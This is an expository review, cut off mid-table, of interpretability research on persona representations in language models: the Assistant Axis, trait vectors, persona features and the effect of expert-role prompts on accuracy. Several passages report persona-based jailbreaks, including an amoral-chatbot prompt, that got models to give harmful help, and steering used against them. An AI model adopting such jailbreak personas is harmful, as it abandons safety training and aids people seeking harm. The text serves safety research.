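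A consultant may be so close to the Assistant because the model represents the two as similar, or because the model hardly stopped being the Assistant when it played a consultant. Lu and colleagues noticed that the models often took on such roles while still describing themselves as language models. The judge's instructions also treated an answer that didn't mention AI as a sign of full role-play, so an ordinary, competent answer about preparing for pandemics could pass as a consultant's, while a ghost's answer would have to sound like a ghost. The experiment can't fully separate the two explanations.

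The list includes "influencer", "podcaster" and "blogger", but none is among the five most extreme roles at either end of the first component. The influencer is at the individual end of Qwen's second component, with the procrastinator, the amateur and the teenager. The podcaster is at the informal end of Gemma's second component, and the blogger is at the passionate end of Llama's third, next to the evangelist. This suggests that the models group these roles more by their casual or personal manner than by their subject matter, although a few extreme positions are weak evidence.

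The podcaster's place in Gemma's lists is especially uncertain. The main text gives one set of lists for the chat model, but the appendix gives the same set for the base model and a different set for the chat model. One of these labels must be wrong, and the podcaster appears in only one of the two sets of lists.

### How much of an ordinary reply lies in this space

Lu and colleagues also measured how much of the variance in a model's activations persona space accounts for when nobody asks for a character. Across 18,777 Assistant replies from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chat models, its components accounted for between 19.4% and 33.6%, depending on the model. Lu and colleagues expect that most of the rest concerns the content and grammar of the replies.

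A poem and a bug report probably differ along the first component even when the same Assistant writes both, so we can't conclude that a fifth to a third of an activation is about character. Lu and colleagues also don't report how much variance an equal number of other directions would cover, which makes it hard to tell whether these percentages are high.

### The Assistant Axis

Because the first component seemed to measure similarity to the Assistant, Lu and colleagues defined a direction that measures it explicitly. If d is the average activation of the default Assistant and r_1 … r_N are the role vectors from fully role-played replies, the Assistant Axis is

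a = d − (1/N) Σ r_i

Suppose the Assistant is at (5, 2) and three roles are at (1, 1), (2, 3) and (0, 2). The roles average (1, 2), and subtracting this from the Assistant's position gives the axis, (4, 0). The second coordinate is 0 because the Assistant and the average role match there. Projecting a new activation onto the axis shows how far it lies towards the Assistant's end.

At the middle layer of all three models, the axis and the first component have a cosine similarity above 0.71, so they are closely related but not identical.

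Lu and colleagues recommend the axis over the first component because the axis means the same thing in every model. The first component captures the largest difference among the roles, which need not be similarity to the Assistant. It wasn't in Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier relative of one of their three models, where the default Assistant was at neither end of the first component.

The formula produces an axis for any model, so the informative findings are that the axis resembles the largest difference among roles in three models and that moving activations along it changes behaviour. The axis also combines everything that distinguishes default replies from the average role-played reply, which could include a sober tone or a habit of writing lists as well as the model's identity as an AI.

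### What the models claimed to be under steering

Lu and colleagues tested the axis on the 50 roles closest to the Assistant, which the models usually played while still identifying as an AI. They gave each role four system prompts and asked five questions, including "Who are you?" and "Are you a large language model?" While the model replied, they steered it away from the Assistant at a middle layer. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, classified each reply as coming from an AI assistant, a human, a nonhuman character or a mystical voice.

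All three models gave up the Assistant's identity more often, but they replaced it with different things:

- Qwen most often claimed to be human. When told to be an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named Alibaba, its developer. When steered, it said it was born in São Paulo. As a debugger, it became Alex Carter, a developer with over ten years of experience.
- Gemma rarely claimed to be human and preferred nonhuman identities. Told to be a judge, it called itself "Judge LawBot" without steering and "the gavel" with it.
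- Llama was the most likely to take on another identity, split evenly between human and nonhuman ones. It sometimes did so without any steering, as when it introduced itself as a planner called Ethan Thompson.

With stronger steering, the models drifted into mystical, theatrical prose. Llama's planner became "Ka'zion", and its moderator became a guardian of the cosmos. Lu and colleagues suggest that this style is the extreme of average role-playing. The list of roles may be part of the reason, since an average that includes ghosts, oracles and leviathans should lean towards the mystical. Lu and colleagues don't report a comparison with random vectors.

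A second test used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Each prompt assigned the model a persona willing to help with something harmful. The models gave harmful answers to between 65.3% and 88.5% of the 1,100 prompts, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without the persona. Steering the models towards the Assistant greatly reduced the harmful answers. In most cases they still engaged with the question but gave harmless advice, such as organising a boycott instead of sabotage. Researchers can also use the same axis to track and limit how far a model's character drifts during a conversation.

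Distance from the Assistant doesn't measure how bad a character is. Lu and colleagues had Qwen play each of the 275 roles for one turn and then asked it a harmful question. Qwen answered harmfully more often when its first reply was further from the Assistant's end, but the correlation was moderate. "Angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

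### Whether the axis exists before post-training

The persona selection model predicts that some form of this arrangement already exists in the base model. Of the three models, only Gemma had a public base version. Lu and colleagues gave that version the replies the chat model had written, recorded its activations and repeated the analysis. The base version's first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the chat model's, and each role's vector was nearly identical in the two versions. Anthropic, which supported the research, reported in its summary that the axes of base and post-trained models "looked very similar".

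This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the base model only read the replies and didn't write them. A ghost's replies use different words from a consultant's, and any network that predicts text well will register the difference. Two closely related networks reading the same words should therefore produce similar averages. The experiment shows that the base model can tell these characters apart in the way the chat model does, but not that it would arrange them like this when writing as them. To test that, researchers could have the base model write the replies itself by prompting it with sample conversations, as Askell and colleagues did in 2021.

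In another experiment, Lu and colleagues steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B with the axes from the chat versions. The base models continued openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", 400 times for each combination of opening and steering strength. Steering towards the Assistant made both models write more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and less often about a religious purpose. They also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Gemma's continuations became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's mentioned creativity and curiosity less.

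*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) objects that these are human helpers, not an artificial identity, and that nobody has reported how much of the variance in base models the axis explains. Lu and colleagues accept the first point and think the axis began as a direction for helpful people, which post-training later linked to being an AI. The steering results fit that account but don't show how prominent the direction was before post-training.

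### Other samples, models and languages

In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) repeated the procedure in Qwen 3 32B with 30 roles and 50 questions sampled at random from the original lists. Their English axis had a cosine of 0.964 with the published one, about the same as between two of their own runs (0.969). A fraction of the data is therefore enough to reproduce the axis.

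The axis transfers less well to other languages. Yoo and colleagues translated the prompts into 30 languages and extracted an axis from each. The cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. The axes from two separate Swahili runs had a cosine of 0.886 with each other, so random variation explains little of that gap. Languages with less text on the web generally had axes that were shorter and less like the English one. The same trends appeared in Gemma 2 27B and, more weakly, in Llama 3.3 70B.

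One possible explanation is that the training text describes assistants differently, or less often, in those languages. Another is that the model plays characters less well in them. Qwen's replies were fully in role 82% of the time in the languages with the most web text and 38% of the time in those with the least. The translations could also have contributed, because GPT-5.6 Sol produced them and no native speakers checked them.

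Chinese is an exception to the trend. Its axis is the longest, even though its cosine with the English axis is only 0.62. Qwen's developer is Chinese. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Chinese-speaking Assistant may have an additional element of rule-following, but they could not test this without the training data.

Steering results differed slightly depending on which language's axis was used. Yoo and colleagues tested a jailbreak in nine languages that asks the model to play an amoral chatbot. When they steered the model away from the Assistant along a language's own axis, it gave harmful help 2.1 percentage points more often than when they used the English axis.

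Smaller studies found similar patterns. In a five-week project, Demir described each role in Gemma 3 27B by its sparse autoencoder features instead of its raw activations, and again found Assistant-like roles at one end of the first component and theatrical ones at the other. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) reports that the order of personas along the main components is fairly stable across layers in Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with average rank correlations of about 0.7 to 0.85.

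### How much depends on the list of roles

None of this tests whether the result depends on the original list of roles. Claude Sonnet 4, a post-trained assistant, helped to choose the roles and wrote the prompts. The list includes many analysts and reviewers and many mythical beings, which may make the contrast between those two groups the largest source of variance. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their list is probably incomplete. Yoo and colleagues drew their 30 roles from the same list. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) uses a different list of 75 social roles, graded from micro to macro, and tests whether the first component follows that scale instead.

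The best evidence from an independent list of personas comes from *PersonaManifold* (Xu, Xu and Wu, 2026). They used about 2,000 personas, including 500 literary characters, with the rest from a collection that covers professions, demographic groups and values. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they estimated that the personas occupy a space of 15 to 23 dimensions. Professions such as teacher, doctor and engineer formed dense clusters, while fictional characters were isolated from one another. This partly supports the division that Lu and colleagues found.

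The same study suggests that straight-line distance may not be the right way to measure this space. Two towns on opposite sides of a mountain can be close on a map but far apart by road. Xu and colleagues measured the equivalent of road distance, the shortest route between two personas that passes through other personas. They then checked whether nearby personas behave alike, using sets of three in which the second persona behaved much more like the first than the third did. The second persona was closer to the first in 61% to 62% of sets by straight-line distance and in 66% to 68% by route distance, compared with 50% expected by chance. Route distance did better, but both results are poor given that the researchers had selected clear-cut cases. Closeness in activation space is only a rough guide to similar behaviour, at least in small models and when the activation comes from the last token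 of each reply.

### What a role vector leaves out

Averaging over many questions removes whatever is specific to one answer, which makes roles comparable but hides how a character's behaviour depends on the situation. Someone who is kind to friends and cruel to rivals would end up somewhere between kind and cruel. Many of the questions are about friendship, happiness, leadership or social policy, and few would require a lawyer to know any law, so a role vector for "lawyer" probably reflects a lawyer's manner and outlook more than a lawyer's knowledge.

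The Assistant Axis doesn't capture all of the Assistant's behavior. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) studied why models accept wrong answers when a note attributes them to a verified source. In five model families, the direction for this deference was almost perpendicular to the axis, and removing the axis had little effect on how often the models deferred. A role's vector can also differ from the vector for a trait the role seems to express. To reduce flattery in Gemma and Qwen models, *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered them with the vectors of roles such as the skeptic. The cosine similarity between each of these vectors and one built specifically for flattery was at most 0.17 in absolute value.

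All 275 roles are types, such as philosopher and naturalist, rather than named people, such as Aristotle and Darwin. An average over general questions would mostly miss what distinguishes a named person from a type. This is consistent with Bas and Novak's finding that their steering vectors worked well for personality traits but poorly for public figures.

Beckmann and Butlin think that named characters may not have their own regions in this space. They ask whether persona space contains separate regions that a model tends to settle into and is hard to move out of. The Assistant's region is their strongest candidate, because it takes pressure from the user to move a model out of it. On their account, Darwin has no such region, and a model that plays him is usually still the Assistant playing a role. The map can't confirm this, because it shows only each role's average position. To test for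 boundaries between regions, researchers would need to place a model between two characters and see whether it stays there or moves towards one of them.

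## Which traits and features a character is built from

A role vector represents each character as a single point. The model could also treat a character as one unit, or it could build the character from parts it also uses for others, such as a cheerful tone, a habit of offering help and some knowledge about dogs. Researchers have looked for such parts by testing traits people already have names for, and by splitting activations into features and examining which ones appear.

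### How contrasting prompts yield a trait vector

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated method that builds a vector for a trait from only the trait's name and description. The researchers applied it to Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, mainly for evil, flattery and a tendency to make things up. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method for the Big Five personality traits and sets out its steps. A strong language model reads the description and writes five pairs of system prompts, one prompt in each pair encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it. It also writes 40 questions, half for building the vector and half for testing it, and a scoring guide for a judge model. The model under study then answers the questions under both kinds of prompt.

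*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which looked for altruism in Qwen 2.5 7B, adds a filter. It keeps a pair of replies only if the judge gives the encouraged reply at least 50 points out of 100 and the discouraged one fewer than 50. If P_i and N_i are the average activations over the two replies in pair i, the trait vector at a given layer is

v = (1/n) Σ (P_i − N_i)

Both replies in a pair answer the same question, so the subtraction removes much of what the question contributes. Other differences between the replies remain, so if the altruistic replies also tend to be longer and warmer, the vector will include length and warmth.

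To test whether the vectors could predict behaviour, Anthropic researchers wrote system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, and measured how far the activations extended along the trait vector before the reply began. Higher values tended to precede replies that showed the trait. Adding the vector also produced the trait, so the vector can cause the trait as well as predict it.

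### Adding traits together

If traits are parts of a character, they should combine. Feng and colleagues built vectors for both ends of each Big Five trait, such as outgoing and solitary. When they added the outgoing and compassionate vectors together, the model's answers to a personality test became more extraverted and more agreeable. Subtracting the compassionate vector instead kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness.

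The ten vectors can't all be roughly perpendicular to one another, although Feng and colleagues describe them that way. Vectors for opposite ends of a trait had strongly negative cosines, as expected, and the vector for "nervous" overlapped with the one for "careless". Feng and colleagues suggest that the training text often describes anxious people as distracted or clumsy.

*Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* proves a theorem about when two traits can coexist. It starts with one trait vector at full strength and adds a second at strength λ. If the traits have a cosine α of zero or more, both can appear once λ is large enough. If α is negative, no value of λ works. A simplified version shows why. Suppose both vectors have length 1 and a trait appears once the activation has moved 1 unit along its vector. The movements are

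first trait: 1 + λα

second trait: λ + α

With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.8, the activation moves 1.16 units along the first vector and 1 along the second, so both traits appear. With α = −0.5, the second trait needs λ = 1.5, which leaves the first at only 0.25. In this simplified version, the conflict arises because the first vector's strength is fixed. With the same α, adding both vectors at strength 2 would move the activation 1 unit along each. Only exact opposites could not be combined.

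Experiments outside the Big Five give less clear results. *BILLY* (2025) merged vectors for a creative persona and an environmentalist. The replies kept the environmentalist's basic content but expressed it in creative language, and the judge models scored them higher for creativity than for environmentalism. However, the judges had to divide 100 points among the personas, so giving one more points meant giving the others fewer. *Personality Vector* (2025) combined five personality traits by adding changes to a model's weights instead of its activations. Each trait was weaker in combination than alone, apparently because the changes overlapped.

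### Why a list of traits may not identify a person

Even if traits combined perfectly, they might not be enough to represent Charles Darwin. Scoring someone as high or low on each of the Big Five gives only 32 combinations. Finer scores would distinguish more people, but they still wouldn't include facts such as Darwin's voyage on the *Beagle* or his theory of natural selection.

This fits the gap that Bas and Novak found between steering for personality traits and steering for public figures. Types such as pirates and vegan advocates fell in between, scoring 67.1 out of 100 with steering and 88.7 with a prompt. A pirate has a distinctive vocabulary as well as a temperament, and Marie Curie also has a biography. But Bas and Novak built a separate vector for each figure, so they didn't test whether adding trait vectors together could produce a figure.

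The choice of traits is also a problem. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) notes that each earlier study covered only a narrow range of traits. It also cites a proof that steering vectors are not uniquely identifiable, which means that a model's behaviour can't show which vector is the correct one for a trait. The trait names come from psychology or safety research, and the model may divide characters into different traits.

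Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to look for the parts into which a model divides a character. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) uses one to break a trait vector into features, then ranks those that promote or suppress the trait. A trait such as extraversion may therefore be a combination of smaller parts.

### Four personas, feature by feature

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) started from features instead of a list of traits. They studied Gemma 3 4B, a small chat model with 34 layers, in three settings. In the first, the model answered as its default Assistant. In the second, the system prompt assigned it one of four personas: a dog called Poppy, a factory robot, a teacher of English called Jane, or Jamy, who cleans a CD shop. In the third, the model wrote a story.

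For the first two settings, the researchers rewrote 100 everyday messages to express 25 emotions. They wrote three versions for each emotion, one about the model, one about the user and one about someone else, making 75 versions of each message. This gave 7,500 samples for the Assistant and 30,000 for the personas. Another 5,000 samples used prompts for a story in which a character expressed one of the emotions, bringing the total to 42,500. Each reply was 50 tokens long.

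They recorded features at layers 9, 17 and 22, at the tokens between the user's message and the reply and at the words "you" and "I". They found 11,755 active features at layer 9, 31,357 at layer 17 and 26,364 at layer 22. Four filters then reduced these to 108, 225 and 196:

- **Rarity:** They dropped features active in fewer than 40% of samples, or 60% for "you" and "I". They must have applied this within each setting, since some surviving features are active only in stories.
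- **Evenness:** They dropped features that were active about equally often for the Assistant, each persona and the stories.
- **Wording:** They changed "You are" to "You're" or "Respond as", reworded the story requests, and dropped features that depended on the original phrasing. They did not apply this filter to "you" and "I".
- **Effect:** They steered the model with each feature in both directions on 12 new prompts. A judge model, Qwen 3.7 Max, compared the results with normal replies and described any consistent change. A feature survived if it had the same effect on at least 10 of 12 replies in at least two of six groups.

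Danilov and colleagues then read the judge's descriptions themselves and sorted the features by effect. The table shows the four main classes. Most of the other features affected layout and grammar or had no consistent effect.

| Class | Effect when added | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative | More vivid, literary writing | 27 | 35 | 30 |
| Tone | A manner such as formal, gritty or childlike | 5 | 48 | 36 |
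| Concept | Subject matter such as animals, teaching or machinery | 2 | 24 | 42 |
| Assistant-inducing | Offers of help, comments on the task, claims to be an AI | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| All surviving features | | 108 | 225 | 196 |

One test prompt gave the model the role of Lyra, an elven archivist. A childlike Tone feature made Lyra describe her "very, very long nose, like all elves". A Concept feature for body parts made her an archivist "of the Upper Torse".

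Some of the Assistant-inducing features replace the character with the Assistant, which discusses how it would play Lyra instead of playing her. Others give the character the Assistant's habits, such as repeatedly asking whether there are any questions. The rest change what the character claims to be, for example by making her say she is an AI.

The judge seems reliable on individual replies. On a random sample of 191, weighted to represent all the replies, it agreed with a human 92% of the time about whether the effect was present. The effect filter is weaker than it looks, though, because many random directions also pass it. When Danilov and colleagues steered with 50 random directions at each of three layers, 36, 30 and 20 of them passed. Most of these had no consistent effect across the groups, and none brought out the Assistant. At layer 9, we would expect two or three of the 36 to do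 so if random directions behaved like the surviving features. At the other two layers, Assistant-inducing features are so rare that finding none among the random directions is little evidence of a difference.

### Style in the middle layers, content later

The table suggests that a persona's tone takes shape in earlier layers than the concepts associated with it. Tone features are rare at layer 9 and most common at layer 17, while Concept features are still becoming more common at layer 22. At layer 17, the janitor has Tone features labelled "gritty" and "American South", the teacher has "friendly" and the dog has "childlike". At layer 22, the robot has Concept features for industry and heavy machinery, and the dog has features for cuteness and fidgeting.

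Individual characters don't follow this order strictly. The dog already has a "dog" feature at layer 9, and the teacher has a "teacher" feature at layer 17. Later layers mostly add detail to a character whose basic type the model has already represented. This fits both the early effect of identity words that Poonia and Jain found and the late separation that Cintas and colleagues found.

The number of surviving features that the Assistant and the four personas all share also falls at later layers, from 24 at layer 9 to 20 at layer 17 and 9 at layer 22.

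### The core that personas share with the Assistant

To compare the settings, Danilov and colleagues counted a feature as present in a setting if its average activation there was at least half of its highest average in any setting. A feature that averaged 10 for the Assistant, 6 for the personas and 2 in stories would count as present in the first two settings but not the third. They repeated the comparison in Llama 3.1 8B, using separately trained sparse autoencoders at layers 7, 15 and 23.

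| Shared features | Gemma: layers 9, 17, 22 | Llama: layers 7, 15, 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant and assigned personas | 30, 44, 24 | 45, 27, 34 |
| Assistant and stories | 1, 7, 4 | 0, 2, 4 |
| Assigned personas and stories | 7, 14, 7 | – |

The assigned personas share many features with the Assistant, while stories share very few. Danilov and colleagues conclude that an assigned persona keeps a core of the Assistant's features and adds its own style and content, and that characters in stories lack this core.

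Some of the shared features are clearly associated with the Assistant. One at layer 17, which makes the model comfort and validate the user, is active in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and for each persona, but in no stories. Another at layer 22, which represents being Gemma, Google's language model, is active in 86% of the Assistant's samples, 68% of the robot's, 28% of the dog's and none of the stories. So even when the model writes as Poppy, its activations sometimes include information about what it is.

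A persona can resemble the Assistant in one respect and not in another. Jane the teacher is the closest in style and subject matter, sharing about twice as many Tone and Concept features with the Assistant at layer 22 as expected by chance. The robot shares only about a third as many as expected but has the strongest Assistant-inducing features. The Assistant Axis reduces similarity to a single number, so it would not distinguish these two kinds of resemblance.

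The contrast with stories is less certain than the counts suggest, because the evenness filter removes features that are equally common in all six groups (the Assistant, four personas and stories). It would keep a feature that is equally common in the Assistant and all four personas but absent from stories, since that feature's evenness score is about 0.90, below the 0.95 cutoff.

The persona and story prompts also differ in more than who is speaking. Two-thirds of the messages to the personas are identical to messages the Assistant received, apart from the line that assigns the persona. Both the personas and the Assistant are therefore replying to an emotional user. A story request has no such user, so a feature for comforting the user would be expected to show little activity. The same problem affects the steering results, where features for most of the Assistant's habits changed the personas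 but not the story characters, who had no user to offer help to. A fairer comparison would include stories in which one character comforts another, preferably with Jane or Poppy among the characters.

The core may therefore reflect partly the task of answering a user, not only the Assistant's identity. The feature for being Gemma is better evidence of a shared identity, because a dog character doesn't need it to console someone. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) studies the related tendency of models to act like assistants when told to play users.

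In *The Assistant in Disguise*, an informal summary of the study, Danilov suggests why a core of traits might remain. Safety training may have made some traits hard to remove, or the model may need them to return to its normal self. The simplest suggestion is that these traits are defaults, and playing a janitor gives the model no reason to change them.

Anthropic's persona selection model describes the Assistant as one of many characters that a network can simulate. In the chat models that Danilov and colleagues tested, though, the personas look more like modified versions of the Assistant than alternatives to it. Both descriptions could be right if pretraining creates many characters and post-training makes one of them the starting point for the rest. The study didn't include a base model, which might not have such a starting point.

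### Immersive Simulation Mode

An assistant can describe an elf or write as one. Danilov and colleagues use "Immersive Simulation Mode" for the state in which the model writes as a character. They link it mainly to two Narrative features at layer 9 of Gemma and one feature at layer 15 of Llama. The table shows the percentage of samples in which each feature was active at least once.

| Setting | Gemma, feature 4360 | Gemma, feature 133 | Llama, feature 101460 |
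|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7.7 | 4.3 | 0 |
| Janitor | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Teacher | 98.3 | 45.0 | 99.8 |
| Robot | 90.8 | 97.5 | 99.9 |
| Dog | 96.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Story on request | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Continuing a story | 20.5 | 100 | 85.8 |

Feature 4360 seems to start the model's immersion in a character. It is active on only a few tokens, mainly at the line break just before the reply, and is usually inactive when the model continues an existing story. Feature 133 stays active during stretches of a character's speech. Without steering, the model had Lyra, an archivist, adjust her spectacles and smooth her velvet robe before introducing herself. When Danilov and colleagues subtracted feature 133, she said, "Okay, hello! I'm Lyra, and I'm the archivist here."

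This may explain why they found no feature for the Assistant's way of speaking. Its plain style seems to be what remains when the immersive features are inactive.

The state can also appear when nobody asks for role-play. Feature 133 was active in 23% of the Assistant's replies to users expressing stress and 16% of its replies to angry ones. Playful messages could also trigger it. When a user called Gemma a "wise digital oracle" and asked it to settle an office dispute, its reply began by describing itself adjusting its "digital spectacles". With the feature subtracted, Gemma went back to an ordinary offer of help.

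Llama's immersive feature never appeared in the Assistant's first reply but did appear in longer conversations. Danilov and colleagues had Qwen 3.7 Max play the user for ten turns, starting from 12 emotional and 12 neutral messages. In the emotional conversations, Gemma's feature was strong from the start, while Llama's rose from zero to its usual role-play level by the fourth turn. In a conversation about tiling a kitchen, Llama was describing its cheek pressed against the user's hair by the tenth turn. In the neutral conversations, the features stayed close to zero in both models.

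The models differ partly because of how the researchers chose the messages. They picked emotional ones that had already activated Gemma's feature, so its immediate response was almost guaranteed. They also told the simulated user to stay upset and, if anything, deepen the immersion. The experiment shows that a persistent user can draw Llama into this state, but not how often it happens in ordinary conversations. In three of the 12 emotional conversations, Llama repeated safety refusals even though the feature was active, so the feature doesn't determine behaviour by itself.

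### Features for famous people

Danilov and colleagues' personas are all invented, so the model's training data contained nothing about this particular Jamy or Poppy. For Darwin or Barack Obama, the model would draw on stored knowledge as well as a style and a type. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found some features in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters that are active for names the model recognises, such as LeBron James, and others that are active for names it doesn't, such as the made-up player Wilson Brown. The features that generalise best across people, films, songs and cities are in the middle layers.

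Other features respond to a kind of person. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) describes one that responds most strongly to words including Spinoza, Chaucer, Machiavelli and Proust. Beneath it is a narrower feature for Newton, Gauss, Euler and Einstein. Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of features, lists one in the small model GPT-2 that seems to respond to a single person. It is labelled as referring to someone named Albert, probably Albert Einstein. GPT-3.5 wrote the label, and it could easily have given the same one to a feature that responds only to the name "Albert".

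The best evidence that a model has parts specific to one person comes from Yona and colleagues, who changed the activity of single neurons. Their list of 200 names in Qwen2.5 7B included 48 people, gods and legendary figures. For 26 of these, suppressing the best candidate neuron damaged the model's recall of that figure without otherwise disrupting the model. The 26 included Abraham Lincoln, Bertrand Russell and Edgar Allan Poe, but not George Washington, Mark Twain or Johann Sebastian Bach. The post-trained version had nearly the same neurons.

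Some of these neurons may respond to part of a name instead of a person. The same neuron was the candidate for both Helen of Troy and the city of Troy, and it passed the test only for the city. Yona and colleagues also measured factual recall, not role-play. If suppressing Lincoln's neuron while the model spoke as Lincoln removed the facts of his life but left his manner intact, that would suggest the model builds a character from separate parts for biography and style.

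## What an expert role changes

Many prompts begin by assigning the model a profession or field of knowledge, as in "You are an expert in contract law". People who write these prompts may believe that the role adds knowledge, helps the model retrieve knowledge it would otherwise leave unused, or changes only the style and emphasis of the answer.

An expert role could plausibly help a model retrieve knowledge it already has. The training text includes lawyers as well as people who misremember the law, so a prompt that suggests a competent writer might lead the model to a better answer. A role can't add knowledge to the weights, because a prompt doesn't change them, and it can only supply facts contained in its own text. "You are an expert in contract law" contains none. If roles do improve retrieval, they should raise accuracy on questions with known answers, and an expert in the right field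 should do better than an expert in the wrong one. If a role changes only style and emphasis, accuracy should stay about the same while tone, length and choice of detail change.

### Early tests and the problem of wording

Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, found an early sign that an expert role improves retrieval. They gave Vicuna-13B, an early open chat model, MMLU questions followed by a line such as "If you were a high-school computer science expert, which answer would you choose?" The model did better as an expert in the question's field than as an expert in an unrelated one. But this gap could also arise if playing a historian made the model worse at computer science. The comparison did not include the model's score with no role, which is needed to tell the two explanations apart.

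*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested four model families on 2,410 factual questions. Adding a persona to the system prompt didn't improve performance compared with using no persona.

Adding "You are a lawyer" to a prompt may also change a model's score for reasons unrelated to law, because models sometimes change an answer when a prompt is reworded, even if its meaning stays the same. To measure this effect, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, had GPT-4 write 29 paraphrases of "helpful assistant". All 30 versions describe the same role, so differences among their scores show how much wording alone matters. The researchers then compared these controls with 162 personas in seven models.

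The controls mostly scored close to the model with no role, while the personas varied much more. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, GPT-3.5's best and worst personas were 38.56 percentage points apart. Part of the difference in variation is expected because the personas outnumbered the 30 controls, and the gap between best and worst tends to widen as a group grows. GPT-4 varied much less, with an average gap of 4.58 points across three benchmarks.

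The content of a role therefore matters, mostly because some roles lower the score. Averaged over the seven models, having no role gave a better result on MMLU as a whole than any of the 162 personas or 30 paraphrases. Expert personas did better as the questions came closer to their field. The psychologist ranked 56th on the whole benchmark, 20th on the social sciences and first on psychology. The two law personas had an average rank of 75 on the whole benchmark and 4 on law, where having no role ranked second. The eleven health personas had an average rank of about 59 even on health questions, where having no role ranked first. An expert role seems to make the model somewhat less accurate outside the expert's field, with most of that loss disappearing inside it.

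### Matching the expert to the question

In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested how much it helps to match the expert role to the task, using nine open models and 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Depending on the model and the kind of expert, the role helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks. The best result came from Llama 3.1 70B, where the role of an expert in a focused area, such as ancient history, improved performance on 37% of the tasks and reduced it on none. In Gemma 2 27B, the role of an expert in a very narrow area reduced performance on 22% of the tasks and improved it on half as many.

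Moving the expert one step closer to the right field, for example from an unrelated subject to a neighbouring one, raised accuracy by an estimated average of only 0.2 percentage points. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the role gives the model access to a particular store of knowledge. Each step up in specialisation raised accuracy by more, an estimated 0.8 points on average, but another model had read each question and written the specialised role to fit it. A role such as "expert in properties of the ceiling function" reveals the question's topic, so it works partly as a hint.

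Irrelevant details often changed the models' accuracy. Luz de Araujo and colleagues told the models that they had a certain name or favourite colour, and in one case accuracy fell by almost 30 points. They reported the worst result from 12 names or six colours, which overstates the typical effect. Still, a favourite colour can lower accuracy by more than the right expertise usually raises it, so a small improvement from a single expert prompt is weak evidence that the expertise helped.

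An expert role can lower a smaller model's accuracy by several percentage points. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, mostly studied models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In their main example, MMLU accuracy fell from 71.6% without a role to 68.0% with a very short role description and 66.3% with a long one. They suggest that a role puts the model in a mode for following instructions, which interferes with recall.

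Their results for Llama 3.1 8B point to another explanation. Matching expert roles lowered its MMLU accuracy from 68.4% to 46.3%, and its social sciences score fell from 77.3% to 21.8%. Forgetting alone wouldn't push a model below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it had probably stopped answering in the expected format or had begun to favour certain letters. A similar problem may affect small models in medicine. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), prompts such as "You are a senior physician" lowered accuracy in all five models tested. With the role prompt, Phi-3 Mini scored 21.5 points lower on a set of medical exam questions than with its best prompt.

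### An emergency doctor sees more emergencies

An expert role can raise a model's accuracy on emergencies without making it better at distinguishing them from routine cases. *The Persona Paradox* (Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested five medical models on whether patients should stay at home, seek routine care or go to an emergency department. The cases were 1,466 emergency patients with a suspected stroke or mini-stroke and 201 people with routine complaints. When the prompt assigned the model the role of an emergency physician or nurse, accuracy rose by up to about 20 percentage points on the emergency cases and often fell by about 10 points on the routine ones.

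The roles also made the models choose "emergency" more often, by as much as 21 percentage points in one model. A model that does this will do better where most patients need urgent care and worse where most don't, even if it ranks the patients by severity exactly as before. This shift toward "emergency" accounts for much of the pattern.

Adding adjectives to the role didn't reliably control the change. HuatuoGPT-o1 72B rated 72% of cases as emergencies with a "cautious" physician role and 69% with a "bold" one, but MedGemma 27B rated 85% as emergencies with the "cautious" role and 87% with the "bold" one. The medical roles did make advice seem safer to clinicians. In a separate test on patients' questions, three clinicians compared answers without knowing which prompt had produced them. They preferred the medical role on safety in 77.5% of the judgements they made with at least 50% confidence.

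### Deeper answers, less obedience

Multiple-choice tests can't measure how good an explanation or a plan is. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o mini 1,140 open-ended questions in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. The model answered each question four times: once with no role, once as a general expert in the field, and twice with a role from a list of 38. The first of these was the role whose text was most similar to the question, and Gemini Flash chose the second from the closest matches. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored the answers from 1 to 5 with the condition hidden.

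| Prompt | Accuracy | Depth | Clarity | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
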